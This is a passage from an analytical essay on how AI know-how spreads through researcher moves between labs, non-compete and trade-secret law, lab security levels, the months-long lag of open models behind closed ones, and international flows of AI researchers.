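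Neither study counts OpenAI or Anthropic as a hiring company, because neither lab was publicly traded at the time. People who leave frontier labs bring their next employer more new knowledge than the average AI worker in these studies does, so each of them should matter more, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

### Moves between frontier labs

Public information about these moves comes mostly from news reports and researchers' own posts. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) lists 27 moves from January 2025 to August 2026, compiled by software from public web pages. Keenable doesn't check such lists, so individual entries could be wrong, but this one links the main groups of moves to reports by Reuters, Bloomberg, Wired and TechCrunch.

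Twelve of the 27 people went from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, when Meta was making very large pay offers. They include Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who left OpenAI's Zurich office together in June. The three had come to OpenAI from Google DeepMind about six months earlier, so three labs employed the same small team within a year. Shengjia Zhao also left OpenAI for Meta that June and became chief scientist of its superintelligence group a month later. Some people moved in the other direction, including Angela Fan, who left Meta for OpenAI in July. Around the same time, OpenAI hired infrastructure leads from xAI.

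In 2026, the most common move on Keenable's list was out of Google DeepMind. Within days of each other in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic along with Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. People also leave large labs for start-ups and sometimes return. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines in early 2025, and two of its co-founders were back at OpenAI by January 2026.

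The true number of moves must be far higher than 27. Meta alone reportedly hired and lost hundreds of research scientists in a year, although many of them presumably had no connection to frontier labs. Journalists write about famous people, so an engineer who knows how to keep 50,000 chips running can change labs without being reported.

Lists also disagree because their compilers follow different rules. Keenable started with about 82 rows, removed duplicates, merged Google with Google DeepMind and cut product executives. Its list covers no Chinese labs, so it omits people who left DeepSeek for Tencent or ByteDance. When Keenable had no starting date, it used the month of the announcement. Another compiler could reasonably include executives or start-ups and get a much longer list. Such lists show the main routes reasonably well, but they are poor evidence of how many people used them.

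### Hiring a whole team

A company can hire a whole team to get more know-how than one person would bring. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its technology. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in August 2024, for a reported $2.7 billion, and with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025, for about $2.4 billion.

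The licence lets the team keep using work that an ordinary recruit would have to leave behind. The team members also already know each other's strengths. And because the start-up stays legally independent, the buyer may avoid the scrutiny a takeover would attract. Britain's competition regulator still treated the Inflection deal as a merger, reasoning that a team and its know-how can amount to part of a business, but it let the deal go ahead.

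These deals may not keep people for long. Shazeer returned to Google through the Character.AI deal and, if Keenable's dates are right, stayed for less than two years.

### Non-competes and garden leave

An employer can have staff sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from working for a competitor for a time after they leave. Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuse to enforce these agreements against employees. Since 2024, the state's law has also covered agreements signed in other states.

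Most other American states enforce non-competes if their length, area and scope are reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, issued a nationwide ban on them in April 2024. A federal court in Texas set the ban aside that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

British courts also enforce reasonable non-competes, so Google DeepMind can delay a researcher's move from its London headquarters to OpenAI, while a colleague in its California offices could move almost at once. British employers often use garden leave too, a paid notice period during which a departing employee may not start a new job. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had paid non-competes of six months for some British staff who worked on its Gemini models and a year for some senior researchers.

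A year's wait between jobs makes a recruit less useful, because her newest knowledge goes out of date and she misses a year of practice. It also takes a capable person out of the talent pool for that year. If 5% of a 1,000-person research staff left each year and had to wait a year, about 50 researchers would be idle at any time.

### What happened when Hawaii banned non-competes

In July 2015 Hawaii banned non-competes, but only for employees of technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) used government payroll data to compare Hawaii's technology workers with workers in its other industries and with technology workers in other states. The ban raised the rate at which people left their jobs by about 11% and new hires' pay by about 4%. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, probably because the ban applied only to new contracts and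 employers rarely renegotiate existing ones.

Hawaii's technology industry is small, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared workers in 30 states from 1991 to 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that didn't enforce non-competes. This comparison is less reliable than the Hawaiian one because states differ in many other ways, but it suggests that non-competes make people change jobs less often and that employers don't compensate them with higher pay.

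### Do companies innovate more when people can leave?

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that when a state made non-competes easier to enforce, its patenting typically fell by 16% to 18%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. The paper tested whether companies do less research when their staff can take the results to a competitor. It used every change in state law on non-competes from 1991 to 2014, most of which came from court rulings, and counted each state's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often.

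Companies spent more on research when they could hold on to their staff, as supporters of non-competes would expect. But inventors moved less, fewer new businesses started, and the overall effect on patents was negative. The most telling result is that patents citing other American companies' work fell twice as much as patents that didn't, as one would expect if people were no longer carrying ideas from one company to another.

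The fall in patents could instead mean that companies kept more of their ideas secret. Johnson and colleagues doubt this, because patents also fell for drugs and medical devices, where companies patent nearly everything since competitors can easily take a product apart and copy it. They also checked whether the inventions had simply moved to other states, and estimate that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patents in the typical field would fall by 23%, slightly more than when one state acts alone. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) also found that stricter enforcement reduced innovation, with larger losses among the most novel patents. They too think the likely cause is that less knowledge travels between firms.

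Some legal scholars think courts should keep enforcing reasonable non-competes. They argue that a company has less reason to train people if a competitor can then hire them away. They also dispute the best-known argument against enforcement, that Silicon Valley overtook the technology companies around Boston because California didn't enforce non-competes and Massachusetts did. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs often, they say, while Californian companies used trade-secret lawsuits and delayed pay to keep staff, and they think the rise of the personal computer explains the difference better. They judged the statistical studies available around 2020 too weak to support a ban.

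Newer studies partly resolve this. Many earlier studies used only a few law changes, but Johnson and colleagues used all of them over 24 years and found the benefit that the legal scholars expected, along with a larger downside. Patents are a poor guide to frontier AI, though, so the result is stronger evidence that knowledge moves with people than it is for any particular number for AI.

There is also evidence that mobility can slow the spread of AI. Chen, Balasubramanian and Forman (2024), in *How does worker mobility affect business adoption of a new technology?*, found that workplaces became less likely to adopt machine learning when their state made it easier for workers to leave. An earlier draft, *How does labor mobility affect business adoption of a GPT?* (GPT means general-purpose technology), reports that adoption fell by 0.6 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.7%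 in 2018. Workplaces with more than 100 employees accounted for the fall, and the effect was stronger where large competitors were nearby. As a check, the economists tested for the same effect on tablet computers, which need much less training, and found no significant one.

Those workplaces were buying analytics software with machine learning built in and had to teach their staff to use it. The risk of people leaving won't make a frontier lab give up machine learning, but the lab might train fewer beginners if it expects to lose them within two years. The fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with AI agents taking over junior work.

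### Trade secrets

Even in California, a company can sue a former employee who takes its trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. People may use their general skills in a new job but may not pass on specific secrets, and in AI the boundary is hard to draw. Knowing that data quality matters more than most people expect is surely a general skill and a file of training settings a secret, but most of what a researcher remembers probably lies somewhere in between.

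The best-known cases mostly involve files. In 2017 Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber over technology that a departing engineer allegedly took, and Uber settled for about $245 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the February 2025 US indictment of an engineer who uploaded Google's confidential AI files before leaving to start his own business. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

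Cases about hiring itself are harder to win. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself. A company can show a court the logs of copied files, but it has no such record when a former employee suggests an idea in a meeting at a new employer. Trade-secret law therefore probably does much more to stop people from taking code than to stop them from using what they remember.

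### What it would take to keep insights inside a lab

A lab that can't control where people go can limit what each of them knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalization and make it the central principle of their RAND report. They set out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | What changes for researchers |
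|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Very little beyond ordinary IT security |
| 2 | A lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it, and leavers go through a formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, spot checks, and software that flags unusual behaviour |
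| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | No Wi-Fi or personal phones in secure areas, searches on the way out, travel approval, and reviews of papers and social media posts |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | No remote work on sensitive insights, government-style vetting, one compartment per person, and possibly living on site |

The first two security levels place little burden on researchers. Working under the third would be much like working for a defence contractor. At the fourth, staff with access to the most sensitive insights would have to report any relationship that might expose them to pressure. At the fifth, a lab might admit only people with an American security clearance, which would exclude many of its foreign staff.

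Compartments would also make the research harder. Marin's team found the cause of a sudden shift in its model's loss because the people watching the run could also check how the data had been shuffled. In a strictly divided lab, the people who saw the loss curve might have no access to the data. Beginners would also learn more slowly, because they would work with fewer experienced people and see less of the process.

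Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an AI coding assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase might reveal one team's methods to another. From level 4 up, they would also ban assistants that run on another company's servers. A frontier lab could use its own model instead, but it would have to limit what each copy could read. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, these limits would affect nearly everyone's work.

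The experts RAND consulted disagreed about the stricter security levels. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against a determined state. Hardly anyone disputed that the strictest measures would be costly, but the report doesn't estimate how much they would slow research. Only one of the 20 experts had expertise in AI research, so any such estimate would have come largely from people who don't do that research.

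Even the fifth level would not stop a researcher from resigning. RAND's measures for people who leave are mostly confidentiality agreements, exit interviews and reminders of the legal consequences. A former employee who had worked in a single compartment would know less of the recipe, but in California she could still join a rival the following week.

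## How many months does a lead in know-how last?

A researcher can take an idea to a rival within a week of resigning. But the rival gains little until its own people can make the idea work, and it may need more time to release a model as good as the original lab's. Published estimates of the lead measure different parts of this process. In the 1980s, news of American manufacturers' development decisions typically reached competitors within 12 to 18 months. One recent estimate is that an AI company's inside information is worth as much as the next 2.5 months of public news. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones (models that customers can use but not download) by about two to ten months, depending on the measurement.

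### Hearing about an idea

For a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American manufacturers that did a lot of research. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year. Imitation took longer. In an earlier survey of 48 new products, Mansfield and colleagues found that rivals had imitated about 60% of the patented ones within four years.

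AI researchers often change jobs and seem to talk freely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that people gossiped about secrets at San Francisco parties, and that thousands of people had access to the most important ones. Labs both lose and gain from gossip. Semiconductor engineers used to share information with rivals partly because they expected to learn something in return.

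Nobody seems to have repeated Mansfield's survey for AI companies. The closest substitute is a guess published in May 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders compare a job at a frontier lab, with the private information an employee normally sees, to a crystal ball that shows Buck everything he would otherwise find out some months later. Buck guessed that the crystal ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job for making AI go well.

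Buck reached the number by overall judgement rather than calculation, after considering what insiders know about safety work, algorithms and what new models can do. He says it is similar to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he doesn't say how many he asked. He would like somebody to do a proper survey.

Buck ranks algorithms as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge because he cares about safety, but a rival lab might want them most. He also hears rumours from several labs, so he would learn less from the job than somebody without those contacts.

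The 2.5-month figure also doesn't measure how long a secret takes to leak, and some secrets have lasted much longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The work that led to o1, its first reasoning model, was under way by November 2023 under the name Q*, ten months before o1's release. But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.

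Buck and Anders think companies now release models sooner because they are under more competitive pressure. When Buck and Anders wrote, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, but it had published test results about a month after starting to use the model internally.

### Learning to use it

A team may know about an idea and still not use it. Marin's engineers knew about QK-Norm but tried several other remedies first. The delay also varies a lot. Google needed about 18 months to improve on GPT-3, while Hugging Face began rebuilding R1's training pipeline within about two weeks.

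Reasoning models are a rare case in which the main dates are public. OpenAI had Q* by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's lead was about four months measured from the release of o1, or about 14 months measured from Q*. The longer figure is within Mansfield's range for development decisions.

Neither figure exactly measures how long DeepSeek took to learn the method. DeepSeek may have begun before it saw o1, since months earlier it had published GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training, so the secret may have lasted partly because nobody realised how valuable it was.

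Older research found much longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how fast ideas spread through the American economy and reported a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and published it, so these lags overstate how long firms needed to start using an idea.

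### Releasing a model that is as good

Most measurements of the gap between models compare open-weight and closed ones, because outsiders can test both. The usual method is to find when a closed model first matched the best open model's score, and count the months between the two models. The result is the age of the closed models that open ones match today. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones.

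Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in October 2025 estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by three months on average. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the measurement for January to late May 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They found a four-month lag and an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so measuring the lag by how long closed models took to gain 8 points would give a result twice as long.

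Single comparisons are even less reliable. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2) both fall inside that range, so on this evidence Kimi K2.6 could have been eight months behind or almost level.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka published another set of lags in December 2026, according to a summary of a GIGAZINE article. The testing company Artificial Analysis often changes the tests in its index, which makes old and new scores hard to compare, so Raschka used one fixed version. For each leading open model since May 2024, he counted the days from the release of the first closed model with an equal or better score to the release of the open model's weights. Most of the lags were between two and six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for R1 and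 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

These lags are measured on release day, when an open model's lag is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out. Twenty-nine days later, on 3 December, it was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open model arrived every 90 days, each 64 days behind on release, the average lag over all days would be 64 + 45 = 109 days, or about three and a half months. Raschka's numbers are therefore closer to Edwards and Emberson's than they look.

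Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It fitted trends for both groups to estimates from the evaluator METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. The figure applies to models running on a provider's servers, and the best open model that fits on a single machine is further behind.

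The lag is often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups tested it:

- yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared scores on an Artificial Analysis index.
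- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. One set had 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The other had simulated networks to attack, including one that takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combined tests of software, science, mathematics and cyber skills, and also scored cyber skills separately.

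| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| British short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| American cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| American tests of all skills | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| British simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

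The simulated attacks gave the longest lag, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because there are only a few. The results also don't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

### Public and private tests

Some of the disagreement comes from developers preparing their models for well-known tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, CAISI's own private test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. The public mathematics tests couldn't show a gap because every model in the comparison scored 95% or more.

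A wider analysis in 2026 found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. Across about 110 such intervals, open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

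The analysts suspect that some open developers let test questions into their training data or tune their models too closely to the tests. But the gap measured on private tests may be too long. To keep the questions secret, people who run these tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly hosted model scores lower than it should. Many benchmarks also leave out some models, so the analysts had to judge, with help from an AI model, which intervals to count.

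*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports an extreme case, in which no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine learning tasks. Raschka's general index puts R1 only 130 days behind. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) added private tests to its own general index and gave hidden questions more weight, to prevent gaming. It also dropped a science test that models had largely mastered.

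The same sources disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. By AISI's tests it has narrowed, with a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In yaroslavvb's chart, the gap peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between two and three and a half months. But in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The chart's peak and the benchmark analysis's low point are a month apart, so the trend depends heavily on the starting date.

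### Why a gap between models is not a gap in know-how

In July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked companies roughly by their best model and placed Google DeepMind seventh of eight, behind Moonshot and Z.ai. Google DeepMind's entry was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of smaller and cheaper models, and few people would conclude from the ranking that the company knew less about training models than Z.ai.

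Compute is probably the largest difference between the labs. Interconnects reports that Moonshot's researchers were shocked by a joking remark that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand powerful chips to use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 (August 2025) as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If a lab with so much less compute is only a few months behind, the gap in know-how may be smaller than the gap between the labs' models.

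Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150.0. If algorithms improve about threefold a year, nearly six months of progress would cut the compute needed to match GPT-5 by a factor of about 1.7. That leaves a factor of nearly seven in the compute gap unexplained. Moonshot might have had much better methods than OpenAI, but it seems more likely that the compute estimates are off or that Moonshot benefited from distillation. Buck and Anders similarly argue that distillation makes open developers' algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are.

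Release dates distort the comparison too. A closed lab may use a model internally for months before selling it, which makes the real gap longer. Open developers also hold models back. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has been growing, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Raschka measures lags up to the day the weights come out, so in such cases they include time when the developer already had the model.

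### What a lead is worth in compute

Better algorithms save compute, so a lead in them can be expressed as extra compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a lead of m months is worth 3^(m/12) times the compute. Historically, the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved every eight months, a slightly slower rate of about 2.8 times a year. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year is about 3.2 times.

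| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | Buck's guess about inside information | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | Open models on a general index, 2026 | 1.44 times |
| 7 months | Open models on cyber tests, upper end | 1.90 times |
| 10 months | Open models on private benchmarks, upper end | 2.50 times |
| 14 months | OpenAI's Q* to DeepSeek's R1 | 3.60 times |

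If a training run costs the leader $1 billion, a rival four months behind in algorithms would have to spend about $1.44 billion to get the same result. That is a real disadvantage, but a small one next to an elevenfold difference in compute. A lead in algorithms alone would have to last more than two years to match that difference.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress is the weakest part of this calculation. Data up to 2023 don't show how fast algorithms improve now that AI does a good deal of the research. If they improved tenfold a year, a four-month lead would be equivalent to 2.15 times the compute. Most of the leads in the table are also gaps between whole models, so they reflect compute and data as well as algorithms.

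Compute can't always replace an idea. Aschenbrenner argued that labs would run out of training data, and that no amount of extra compute would then produce a better model without a new method. A lab in that position would have to find the method itself or wait for it to spread.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. If the labs kept their secrets, he expected them to be years ahead, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the rate of progress he estimated, a tenfold advantage requires a lead of two years and a hundredfold advantage requires four.

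The labs did become more secretive, as he expected, but the gaps between models have been much shorter than two years. He could argue that this is because the secrets leaked. The lack of public evidence for a large theft is only weak evidence against this, since successful spies keep their thefts secret. But published research, distillation and Chinese researchers' own discoveries could also explain the short gaps.

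Reasoning models are the best available test of how long a lead lasts, because Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as one of the likely breakthroughs. OpenAI kept its method secret, but DeepSeek had a good one within four months of o1's release. DeepSeek had already published the main algorithm behind its version, so it could have caught up without theft.

Aschenbrenner cared about the lead mostly because it would give the leader time to make AI safe. He thought one to two years would leave a reasonable margin and one to two months would leave none. Most current estimates fall between these ranges. Buck and Anders expect the lead to shrink further in the near term, then perhaps grow once a company's own AI greatly speeds up its research. A company confident of staying ahead would have less reason to release its models, less information might spread through gossip, and outsiders two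 months behind would be missing far more than they are now.

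## Which countries gain and lose researchers?

Aschenbrenner worried about one country's lead over another, and any such lead depends partly on the people who live and work there. Some studies compare where AI researchers with papers at a big conference studied with where they work now. Others track researchers' moves and calculate each country's net flow, the number who move in minus the number who move out. Both kinds of study show the United States still gaining researchers from abroad, and the conference studies show China keeping far more of its own than it used to.

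### Authors at one conference

The best-known conference study is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute. It compares NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022, using random samples of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022. MacroPolo searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for each author's degrees and current employer. It counted people as coming from the country where they took their first degree, so someone who grew up in Iran and went to university in Canada counts as Canadian.

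MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of 186 papers (1.96 × √(0.25/186) ≈ 0.07). A sample of 867 people chosen independently would have a smaller margin, but co-authors often work in the same place, so each extra author on a paper adds little information.

In September 2026 Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a much larger study of the same conference. They tracked 3,153 of the 9,617 authors from 2022 and 10,280 of the 25,677 from 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

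| | Tracker, 2019 | Tracker, 2022 | Carnegie, 2022 | Carnegie, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Share of China-educated authors who work in China | 37% | not given | 57% | 69% |

The American share differs by four percentage points between the two samples of 2022 authors, which is within the Tracker's margin of error. The change between 2022 and 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

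Although the US share of authors fell, the conference grew quickly. If the authors Carnegie tracked are typical of the rest, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 (46.4% of 9,617) to 8,800 (34.2% of 25,677), and the number in China roughly quadrupled, from 2,600 to 10,400. China relied almost entirely on its own graduates, since 97% of the tracked authors who work there took their first degree in China. Only 34% of those who work in the United States took their first degree in the United States.

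The study could track only authors who keep a structured online profile of their education and job, so its sample may not be typical. Miserocchi and colleagues had trouble matching Chinese authors, which suggests that researchers in China are less likely to keep such a profile. If so, the study understates China's share.

Like other counts of authors, these samples miss engineers who never publish, and a country could gain hundreds of authors without gaining anyone who has run a large training job. MacroPolo looked separately at authors whose papers NeurIPS chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2%. In 2022, 26% of that group were from China, up from a tenth in 2019, and 28% were from the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024).

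A web page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labelled "Version 3.0" has newer figures, but they are best ignored. It is on a site that carries MacroPolo's archived work, but it names no publisher, and MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing more on that site. The page also gives the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019 as 16%, while the original Tracker had 37%.

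### The 100 researchers who were in America in 2019

A conference sample from a single year can't show whether researchers stay where they are. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed up on the Tracker's 2019 sample, which Sheehan had helped to build. That sample included 100 authors from China who worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

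That is an average loss of about 2.3% a year. With only 100 people the figure is rough, and a 95% confidence interval for the share who stayed runs from about 79% to 92%. That share is still high for six years that included visa delays, a pandemic and a series of espionage cases against Chinese-born scientists, many of which failed. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 now work for companies and 40 are professors.

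Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that fewer of China's best researchers were coming to America. This is compatible with high retention, which measures only whether those who had already come stayed. Most researchers settle where they go to graduate school. In the 2022 Tracker, 80% of those who went to graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 90% of those who went in China stayed in China.

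Suppose 100 promising Chinese students finish their first degrees, 50 of them go to graduate school in America, and 80% of those stay. America gains 40 researchers. If only 25 go, it gains 20. A study that followed people already in America would miss this drop, because the stay rate is 80% in both cases. The 100 researchers who were followed had all arrived by 2019, so their careers can't be used to measure how many students decided in 2023 not to come.

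There is good evidence that China is keeping a larger share of its graduates, but much weaker evidence that the number leaving for America has dropped. In Carnegie's larger study, the share of China-educated authors working outside China fell from 43% to 31%. Because the total number of China-educated authors grew so much, the number working abroad would still have risen, from roughly 1,900 to 4,600 on the same scaling as before, though some of that growth only reflects a conference that accepts many more papers. Damien Ma also found that people from China make up a larger part of the researchers working in the United States than they did three years earlier, by four percentage points according to the Greek news site InfoCom.

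The effects of the newest policies may not be visible yet. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* reports that many of the researchers in the study decided to study or work in America years before the recent visa restrictions.

### The 89% fall

According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and it fell by 80% in the latest year. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, Stanford's own summary, repeats this about "AI scholars" under the heading "America's Draw Fades".

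The chart behind the claim plots something slightly different, the net flow of AI authors and inventors in Zeki Data's records, as a 12-month rolling average. Stanford HAI reports that net flow for the United States fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If the claim's 89% figure comes from the same series, net flow in 2017 was about 236.

The chart shows that America's net gain has shrunk by about nine-tenths, but it doesn't separate arrivals from departures. The drop could come from fewer people arriving, more people leaving, or both. If 500 people arrived each month and departures rose from 175 to 474, the net gain would fall from 325 to 26 even though arrivals hadn't changed.

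The chart's values appear to be people per month averaged over a year, because the 2025 values for all 21 countries are multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the American net gain was about 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in the year to the 2022 peak. Zeki counts 220,520 such people in the United States, so even the peak gain added less than 2% a year. A fall in the net gain slows the growth of the American pool, but the pool hasn't started to shrink.

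Zeki's data for the last year are especially uncertain because they rely on public work. Someone who moved in late 2025 may not appear to have moved until their next paper comes out, which would make recent flows look smaller than they were. A move from a university in Toronto to a secretive frontier lab might never appear in the records.

Zeki doesn't cover China, so its data also can't show how many researchers returned there. Coverage of the Index encouraged readers to link such returns to America's weaker appeal to researchers by reporting that weakness alongside China's gains. Fortune (2026), for example, quoted a line about China having nearly erased the American lead, but Stanford's summary supported that line mostly with evidence about models, papers and patents.

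### Countries outside the two leaders

Among the other countries in Zeki's data, India had the largest net loss in 2025, about 200 people. Canada's net loss was about 85 and Germany's about 29, while Britain had a net gain of about 62. These numbers are tiny compared with the tens of thousands of researchers Zeki counts in each country.

India's losses look far worse in conference samples than in Zeki's data. Of the 411 authors in Carnegie's 2025 sample who took their first degree in India, only 10% work there. Both results can be right, because many Indian researchers leave as students, before they have published anything, so Zeki would first record them in the country they moved to. MacroPolo's Tracker found a fifth of Indian researchers working in India in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. But if about 6% of the Tracker's authors were from India, as in Carnegie's 2022 sample, that fifth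 was about ten people.

Ma and Yang conclude that Asia outside China is rising and Europe is faltering. South Korea has overtaken India as a source of NeurIPS authors. Even so, three-quarters of the 2025 authors work in China or the United States.

### Going back to China

*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China. They tend to have a first degree from China, a doctorate from the West and some years' experience at a big Western company. According to *归国者*, the Chinese version of the article in The Business Times, their number is still fairly small but many hold very senior jobs. Wu Yonghui, who worked on Gemini as a vice president of research at Google, now heads research for ByteDance's AI arm. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning work on Gemini, joined Alibaba in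 January 2026.

Chinese companies are recruiting hard. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes a Beijing headhunter who booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced layoffs in April 2026. Some of the headhunter's clients had given permission to match or beat Silicon Valley pay. Local governments also offer incentives, with Shenzhen advertising tax breaks and more than $700,000 in subsidies for qualified returnees.

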